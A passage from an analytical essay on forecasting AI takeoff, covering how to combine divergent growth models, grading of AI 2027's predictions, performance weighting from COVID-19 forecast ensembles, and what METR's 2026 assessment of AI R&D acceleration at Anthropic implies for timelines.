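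The main disagreement is therefore about how soon machines can do nearly everything. Putting Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 into Tadepalli's formula supports this. It lowers r for the share of tasks from 3.45 to about 1.9, but r stays above the threshold because time horizons have been growing so fast. The comparison is rough, since σ for AI research tasks may differ from σ for the whole economy.

Critics of the weak-links view also focus on speed. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest case, but expects at least 30% because automation will come earlier. The published figures in Jones's paper have also changed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey quotes it as projecting 4% higher output by 2040 and a detectable growth explosion some time after 2100. Those figures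 apparently come from an earlier draft than the one in which income becomes infinite around 2060.

A software explosion might also leave the economy on the slow side of its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at others. A takeoff model with r above 1 and a growth model with 2.5% growth could then both be right.

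### Averaging 2% and 18%

Suppose one model predicts growth of 2% a year, another predicts 18%, and a forecaster gives them equal weight. The mean rate is 10%, which would make the economy 6.7 times as large after 20 years. But the economy would grow to 1.5 times its current size under the first model and 27.4 times under the second. The mean of those multiples is 14.4, which would require growth of about 14% a year.

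| Years ahead | At 2% | At 18% | Mean size | Yearly growth implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 2.29 | 1.70 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 5.23 | 3.23 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 14.3% |
| 40 | 2.21 | 750 | 376 | 16.0% |

The last column shows another problem. Both models have constant growth, yet their mean appears to accelerate because the faster one makes up a growing share of the total. Someone who saw only the averaged path might wrongly conclude that the forecasters expect growth to speed up.

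Neither 10% nor 14% is a good summary. If each model's growth rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the combined distribution has two peaks with almost no probability midway between them. The chance of growth between 8% and 12% is about 0.1%, compared with 19% under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the combined one. Reporting "10%, plus or minus 8" would therefore suggest that growth near 10% is the most likely outcome, although the combined distribution makes it very unlikely.

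Reporting two cases with a probability for each is much better than averaging them. With a 70% weight on the slow model, the forecast would be a 70% chance that the economy grows to about 1.5 times its size in 20 years and a 30% chance that it grows to about 27 times. A government planning its electricity supply can then build for the first case and keep the option to expand for the second. If it planned for the equal-weight mean of 14.4 times, it would build nearly ten times what it needed in the first case and about half of what it needed in the second.

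In *AI links, 8/21/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones describing two scenarios, one with drastic acceleration and one close to business as usual. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still leans towards delay, because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The probabilities of the two cases can be averaged even though the growth rates can't. Each forecaster gives a probability that the feedback will be strong enough by some date, and a linear or log-odds pool combines these probabilities. A model with a single fixed value of r is harder to use, because it gives a probability of either 0 or 1. The forecaster must first estimate how likely r is to fall on each side of the threshold, given how poorly it has been measured.

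Two cases are also too few if many plausible values lie near the threshold, as they do in Tadepalli's draws. It would be worth adding a third case, in which growth speeds up for some years and then levels off. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts" and expect them if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

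### What the opposed models share

Models on opposite sides of the threshold can still share an error. The NBER paper and Jones and Tonetti both take their numbers for how fast ideas get harder to find from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Tadepalli's task model works in nearly the same way as Jones and Tonetti's, and takes its σ of 0.61 from GATE. Like the AI Futures Model, it takes its time horizons from METR.

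They also share an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to a power of A, so growth either fades, stays steady or makes A infinite at a fixed date. Ord points out that other equations allow outcomes between the last two. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, for example, growth speeds up forever but A never becomes infinite. Ord also shows that A can't become infinite in finite time unless the duration of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new AI always takes at least a week, growth has to fall behind the equation's prediction before the date when A would become infinite.

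Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies an even more widespread assumption, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. The standard models assume this even though they allow for some duplicated work. Trammell finds it implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

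Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully go on at once, and better tools can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual threshold still applies. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. This last case looks like the r = 1 model that came from averaging the models with r = 0.6 and r = 1.4, but it follows from a mechanism that neither of those models contains.

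With the limit, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion with fixed inputs, so every model that omits the limit may overstate the chance of an explosion. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Tadepalli leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, and Ord notes that models of this type describe a growing supply of AI labour, not AI that becomes more intelligent. Trammell adds that AI researchers could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so a forecaster who allows for them should widen the range on both sides of the threshold.

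## Scoring AI forecasts against events, from AI 2027 onward

Nobody can check a forecast of takeoff yet, but some forecasters have published predictions for the years before it. The AI 2027 scenario follows a fictional AI company from 2025 to 2027 and gives dated predictions for its computing power, revenue and the abilities of its AI systems. In February 2026, two of its authors graded the predictions for 2025. If grades like these are reliable, forecasters could use them for performance weighting, as climate scientists do when they weight models by how well they reproduce past warming.

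### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, turned each quantitative prediction into a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase therefore took about six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third. Lifland reported the official grade as 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. It is presumably higher because it used more exact dates.

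Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute was mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had to guess the size of the largest training runs because companies keep it secret. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%.

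The score for METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

The grade for *uplift*, the speedup that AI gives to software research, was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on Second Thoughts that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting level. Suppose, for example, that they predicted a rise from 1.30 to 1.60 times the unaided speed, and the real rise was from 1.05 to 1.35. The size of the increase would match the prediction, but measured from the predicted starting point of 1.30, uplift would have risen by only 0.05 out of 0.30, or 17%.

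Averaging by category puts the overall pace between 58% and 66% of AI 2027's, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* favours the category average because most of the uncertainty about timelines is about how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Averaging by category also keeps the seven compute predictions from dominating the result, which matters because they are likely to be right or wrong together, much like several versions of one climate model.

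In AI 2027, takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by the grade of 0.65 gives a new forecast of 32 to 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the 84% figure, it would begin in the spring of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow down, so they moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

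A note added in July 2026 raised the grade to about 75% based on newer data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. By then the forecasters had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where SWE-bench had done badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well. So it is hard to tell how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from the different list of predictions.

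### Later by modelling, earlier by evidence

The forecasts changed over the same period as the grades. The table shows the two forecasters' medians after they adjusted for factors outside their models. The milestones differ slightly, because the superhuman coder is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder and Kokotajlo's first figure is for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
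| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |

The December model's forecast was three to five years later than the previous one, mostly because of modelling changes. *AI Futures Model* attributes only about 0.6 years of the delay to slower-than-expected growth in time horizons. Lifland's personal median moved less than the model's because Lifland had already added time in April for undiscovered mistakes.

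Four months later, the forecast dates moved about 18 months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to new measurements. METR's new version of its test suite showed a faster trend, and the newest AI systems had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant doubling time of four months. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from a new guess about what the measurements mean.

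These changes were small compared with the forecasters' earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, close to Holden Karnofsky's at the time, and 2038 by early 2024. Anyone weighting forecasters by past performance has to decide which of these forecasts to score.

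### What a performance rule would have done

Suppose a fast forecast expects progress at AI 2027's pace and a slow one expects half that pace, which would delay the superhuman coder from March 2027 to early 2029. Take the climate scientists' performance weight, exp(−(D/σ)²), with D as the gap between the forecast pace and the graded pace, and set σ to 0.3. The result depends heavily on the choice of grade:

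| Graded pace | Source of the grade | Weight on the fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average by category | 13% |
| 65% | February, headline figure | 25% |
| 75% | February, mean of single predictions | 50% |
| 84% | February, median of single predictions | 73% |
| 70–90% | August | 36–84% |

The four February grades come from the same 15 predictions, but the fast forecast's weight ranges from 13% to 73% depending on which grade is used. With so few predictions, the weights mostly reflect how the analyst grouped them.

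In April 2025 there were no results to grade the forecasts against, so the rule would have weighted them equally. By late 2025 it would have favoured slower forecasts, as some prominent researchers did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying in October that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". Using the headline grade in February, the rule would have cut the fast forecast to a quarter of the weight. Within two months, coding had progressed faster than the AI Futures Project expected. By November, METR's study of Anthropic, which the website Globaia summarises, had estimated that performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before.

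Equal weights would have fit that evidence better than the February weights. Weights based on the middle of the August range would have slightly favored the forecast that the evidence supports, with 64% on the fast forecast. This is a weak test because METR's figure is for one company and the date of full coding automation is still unknown.

Scores on recent events also can't distinguish between forecasts that agree about those events. FutureSearch had an overall median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. But Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch's forecasters roughly accepted the others' forecast for the first stage, in which AI masters a benchmark of research tasks. They disagreed about the later steps, adding 8 months for handling very large codebases, 14 for working without ready-made tests or detailed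 instructions, 7 for becoming cheap and fast enough, and 10 for unforeseen problems. Those 39 months come after the benchmark stage, so a score for that stage would have given FutureSearch and Lifland the same weight.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about a survey of forecasts for 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the scores are somewhat informative. But a person can also expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, and high scores wouldn't count against that person's forecast. Epoch AI names this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the company Mechanize.

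### COVID-19 forecasts, scored every week

Epidemic forecasters have much better conditions for testing weights. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected many teams' weekly forecasts of the deaths each state would report one to four weeks later, and it soon added forecasts of cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the combined forecast. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) weighted the teams by past performance and reported the results in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*.

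Each team submitted a set of quantiles, such as the number that it thought deaths had a 90% chance of not exceeding. If a team puts its 90% quantile at 120 deaths and 100 occur, the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 20, or 4. If 140 occur, it is 2 × 0.9 × 20, or 36. The second penalty is nine times as large because deaths should exceed the 90% quantile only one time in ten. The average penalty across all the quantiles is the *weighted interval score*, and a lower score is better.

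Ray and colleagues divided each team's score by that of a baseline that projected the latest count forward. They then gave team m a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative score of m)

If θ is 0, every team gets the same weight. If θ is 5, a team with a relative score of 0.7 gets 4.5 times the weight of a team that only matches the baseline. Each week, they chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks. They used only data available at the time, because health departments revised their counts and a revision could change which teams scored well.

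Ray and colleagues found that performance weights did better than equal weights during development, from July 2020 to April 2021. They then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. Performance weights still did better for US deaths in nearly every week, but they did worse for US cases and for both cases and deaths in Europe.

Deaths follow cases, so good teams could use recent cases to predict changes in deaths, and the same few teams stayed good. Cases have no comparable early signal. In July 2021, only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, so the weighting rule raised its weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave. Ray and colleagues later calculated the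 ideal weights for each week and found that they poorly predicted the next week's ideal weights.

The European result probably just reflects a shortage of forecasts for some countries. The method kept only the ten best teams, and about half of the European models covered just a few countries.

Limiting any one model to 20 or 30% of the weight greatly improved the weighted forecasts of US cases. Ray and colleagues found this by looking back at past data, so it is weaker evidence than the test on new forecasts. Using the median of the forecasts instead of the mean was a simpler change and the most reliable improvement. It protected the ensemble from extreme outliers, such as those that followed a reporting error in Ohio. But a median would also have ignored the one model that predicted the Delta wave, and AI forecasters who use one could miss a lone correct forecast in the same way.

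Adding a different kind of forecaster may help more than adjusting the weights. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined computer models with the judgments of people on two forecasting platforms. The combination predicted US COVID-19 cases better than the models alone and deaths about equally well, although the study covered only six forecasts of each.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

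Equal weights often do about as well as estimated ones in other epidemic forecasts too, and economists have a name for this kind of result, the "forecast combination puzzle". A common explanation is that estimating the weights adds an error of its own. Equal weights miss the best possible weights by a fixed distance. Estimated weights miss them by a random amount, which shrinks as the analyst collects more past errors, and they are the better choice only if their typical miss is the smaller of the two. For two forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, this gives a rough minimum for the number of past errors needed from each:

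| Error variances | Best weight on the better forecast | Largest possible gain over equal weights | Past errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67% | 11% | 7 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 60% | 4% | 23 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 55% | 1% | 120 |

When two forecasts are similar in quality, finding the better one takes a lot of data and brings little benefit. The table also assumes that past errors are independent and that neither forecaster gets better or worse. The second assumption didn't hold for the COVID-19 models, and neither is likely to hold for AI forecasts.

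Correlation between the forecasts' errors makes the best weights even harder to estimate. If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 2, the best weight on the more accurate one is 67% when their errors are independent and 82% when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 118%, with minus 18% on the other forecast. An analyst who slightly misjudges the correlation may therefore choose weights far from the best ones.

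This is an argument against estimating weights from a short record, but it doesn't justify counting copies as separate forecasts. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for teams with very similar models, and suggest grouping such teams before averaging.

### Scoring what can be scored

AI forecasters have a much weaker track record than the Hub. According to Sarma and colleagues, the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. METR's change of test suite in early 2026 also altered the trend that the AI Futures Model extrapolates. By contrast, Ray and colleagues' final test covered about 45 weekly rounds in every state. Those results were far from independent, since one wave hits many states at once, but they included two distinct waves. AI forecasts can be tested against only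 one history, in which full automation of coding will happen at most once.

Short-range forecasts do get resolved. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is an unusually long public record, but a hit rate of 48% is little evidence of good or bad calibration unless each prediction came with a probability. A forecaster who gave every prediction an even chance should expect half of them to fail.

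RAND's review recommends comparing influential models with outcomes as evidence comes in, and holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Such comparisons are useful even if the scores aren't used to weight the models, because they can reveal an error that all the models share. Measurements of algorithmic progress revealed such an error in biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model. The fix was to correct the input in both models, since reweighting them would have left the error in place. Scores have also changed forecasters' minds. In 2022, Lifland moved the median for AGI ten years earlier after badly underestimating progress on a benchmark of mathematics problems and another of general knowledge.

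Intermediate scores are also more useful if forecasters choose quantities on which their models disagree. Schwarz gives an example that takes only a year to check. The AI Futures forecasters expected the price of running an AI of fixed ability to fall about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to 10-fold. A result near either figure would help settle one of the disagreements behind their different dates. The scoring should also include very simple forecasts for comparison. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) tests its weights against an unweighted average and the assumption that the latest count will continue. For AI, the equivalents would be an equal-weight average of the models and a plain extrapolation of the current trend.

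## Three methods that agreed in August 2026, and the evidence of November

Forecasters without a long track record to score often look for reassurance in agreement between different methods. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that three ways of running its model gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Less than three months later, new evidence from inside Anthropic surprised the project's forecasters.

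### Three ways to set one threshold

The AI Futures Model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the forecasters had based on METR's time horizons alone. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. So the forecasters added two methods.

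One method uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. The other uses the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a guess at a company's revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters allowed for this by assuming that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

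The uplift method has a simple version with three inputs. If the excess doubles every d months, the time until the Automated Coder arrives is

d × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures from the update.

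| Input changed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift makes the most difference, and the evidence on it is poor. METR thinks its experiment underestimated it because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The forecasters think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift.

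Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the resulting distributions in a linear pool. AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight because the value an Automated Coder would need is clearer and the trend looks closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, though, and track coding ability more directly than revenue does.

The forecasters were surprised that the three methods gave such similar dates and called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had agreed "independently", since the parameters were guessed without working out the dates they implied, and narrowed the forecast slightly as a result. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their views, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing uplift parameters.

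Their forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjusting for factors outside the model, were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are up to 26 months apart, although all three people used the same model and methods. Halstead also adjusted the model's output in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo, cutting its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. Jackson and colleagues point out that divergence between models shows which assumptions matter most. Here the disagreement between people was probably more informative than the agreement between methods, because it showed how much the forecasts depended on personal guesses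 about the inputs.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of agreement since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins published *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model of a population leaves things out, so a result might come only from the model's simplifications. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result shared by all the models probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

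Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them may be false, they might agree because of an assumption they share, and Levins had not explained how to tell whether models are independent. Levins replied that the models share a core and differ in their details, so their agreement shows that the result follows from the core, which then needs support from observation.

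Agreement among models should raise confidence in a prediction if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examined several arguments for trusting predictions on which climate models agree, and found that none of them held for the models of the time.

A numerical example illustrates Parker's condition. Suppose a model outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the claim starts with even odds. One yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, which raises the probability to 73%. Three independent yeses multiply the odds by 2.67³, or 19, which raises the probability to 95%. If the three models are copies of one another, three yeses raise the probability only to 73%.

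Usually nobody is sure which case applies. With an even chance of either, the probability of three yeses is the average of the two cases:

- If the claim is true: (0.8³ + 0.8)/2 = 0.656
- If the claim is false: (0.3³ + 0.3)/2 = 0.164

The odds are then about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Because independent models often disagree and copies never do, three yeses raise the chance that the models are copies from 50% to 67%. This is why the result is below the midpoint of 73% and 95%.

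If models might share a fault, agreement among more of them can be weaker evidence. Suppose the models are otherwise independent, but there is a 20% chance of a fault that makes all of them return yes whether or not the claim is true. Three yeses then make the claim only 73% likely to be true, and ten make it 59% likely. Without the fault, ten models would all return yes for a true claim only 11% of the time, so when all ten do, the fault is the more likely explanation. Adding more models can't help much if nobody has ruled out such a fault.

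### What the three methods had in common

In Levins's terms, the August methods shared a very large core. The part of the AI Futures Model that turns AI ability into coding speed has three settings: coding uplift today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of ability at which AIs can do every task well enough to count as an Automated Coder. The variation in difficulty determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once. Forecasters can use time horizons or revenue to choose the required ability level directly. In the uplift method, they instead enter the growth rate of uplift and use the model to calculate that level.

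The rest of the model is the same for all three methods, including the forecasts of compute and staff and the effect of automation on the pace of research. Halstead noted that the compute and staff forecasts were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. The model also assumes, whichever method sets the threshold, that AIs will eventually do every coding task. A reader questioned this assumption under the August post, arguing that AI could make programmers faster by any factor and still be useless without them. The forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever.

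A made-up example shows how the shared parts can produce agreement. Suppose the three methods imply that an Automated Coder needs 20, 22 and 25 more ECI points, and the shared model forecasts growth of 15 points a year. The forecasts are then 16, 18 and 20 months. If AI research speeds up immediately and ability grows by 30 points a year instead, the true times are 8, 9 and 10 months. The original forecasts agreed to within four months, but each was twice as long as the true time.

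Kokotajlo had some reason to call the methods independent, since METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of data. The methods' agreement showed that the date didn't depend much on which of these trends set the threshold. This was useful because the choice of threshold had been one of the model's weakest parts, but it provided very little evidence about the rest of the model.

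### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

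The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

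Adding unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone with access only to released models could have seen one sudden jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

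Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had "multiple plausible interpretations". Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

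METR seems to have used its own judgment, even though the data came from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

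### What surprised the forecasters

Lifland and colleagues took METR's results to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They probably got this by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same conversion turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4, and its all-developer figure of 1.4 into 1.3.

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The forecasters now calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in the August grades the speedup from AI had been well behind it.

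The August methods had agreed on the date of the Automated Coder. That date is still in the future, and an arrival in 2027 or 2028 would fit the August forecasts well. The November surprise concerned the pace of all AI progress in one particular month, which depends on much more than coding. It cast doubt on the model that had turned all three thresholds into dates, but it did not prove the agreed dates wrong.

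There is a good case that the mistake was in the parts the methods share. The figure of less than 4% came from a weighted mixture of the three methods, so a method with a third of the weight must have given the event a probability of less than 12%. The choice of method also directly changes only one setting, while the research speedup depends on everything that follows from that setting.

Cotra's estimate of how productive Anthropic's researchers must now be also supports this. If software and hardware each normally contribute half the growth in effective compute and hardware doesn't speed up, software has to improve three times as fast to double that growth. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

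Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, and Cotra thinks sustaining the faster pace for several months may have required an uplift of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

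Kokotajlo's simple model started with a coding uplift of 2 in August, which implies about 2.5 by November. Uplift should be higher for coding than for research as a whole. If Cotra is roughly right, the estimate of current uplift that all three methods used was several times too low. Starting the simple model from an uplift of 10 in November would bring the Automated Coder forward from May 2028 to April 2027. Alternatively, extra labour may speed up research more than Cotra assumes. In that case, the uplift estimate may have been closer to correct, and the error was in how the model converts labour into progress. All three methods share that conversion too.

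The remaining possibility is that METR's estimate is too high and the model was close to right. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The all-developer figure would put AI's contribution at 1.3, the top of that range. But Greenblatt was not an independent check on the model, since Kokotajlo had used his private estimate of labour uplift as evidence in August. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought uplift was growing more slowly.

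Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the parameters and to the model itself, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. A mistake in the parts the methods share looks most likely, and today's uplift is the first input to check.

### Six new forecasts from one company's data

By 10 November, all the AI Futures forecasters had moved their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They cited METR's report as the biggest single reason and supported the new date with six methods:

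| Method | SAR date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate and the model's parameters |
| Extrapolating research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate, plus self-reported uplift in the later version |
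| Extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of takeoff | Sometime in 2027 | Assumption that a software explosion happens |
| Extrapolating labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reported uplift |

The first three methods use METR's estimate, which came from Anthropic's data. The automation graph is also Anthropic's, and the self-reports appear to come from its staff. Davidson's model assumes that a software explosion happens, so its date is not evidence that one will. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, much as Thomas Kwa's model was. The six dates therefore provide much less evidence than six independent estimates would.

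Others were also impressed by the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's graph to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 and described this as "lining up with other methods". But most of those methods also started with Anthropic.

The evidence does vary in kind. Benchmark scores can mislead because a company trains its models on similar tasks, while employees can overestimate how much AI helps them. One error can occur without the other, so some of the agreement is real evidence. The self-reports are probably the weaker source. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The two surveys behind Kokotajlo's doubling time also weren't comparable, because the earlier one reported a median for people selected for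 heavy use of Claude Code and the later one reported an average.

Lifland and colleagues point out that several of the extrapolations may be too slow because they leave out any further speedup from automation. This is a fair reason to expect earlier dates than these methods give, but it doesn't make the methods more independent of one another. Data from another leading developer would test the conclusion much better than a seventh way of extrapolating Anthropic's data.

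### Keeping only the runs that fit

The earliest date in the table came from filtering. The AI Futures Model draws its parameters at random and simulates the future thousands of times. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from an observation, since parameters that give the wrong result for the present deserve less trust. It also narrows the forecast, because the remaining runs have similar speeds today and so tend to have similar dates.

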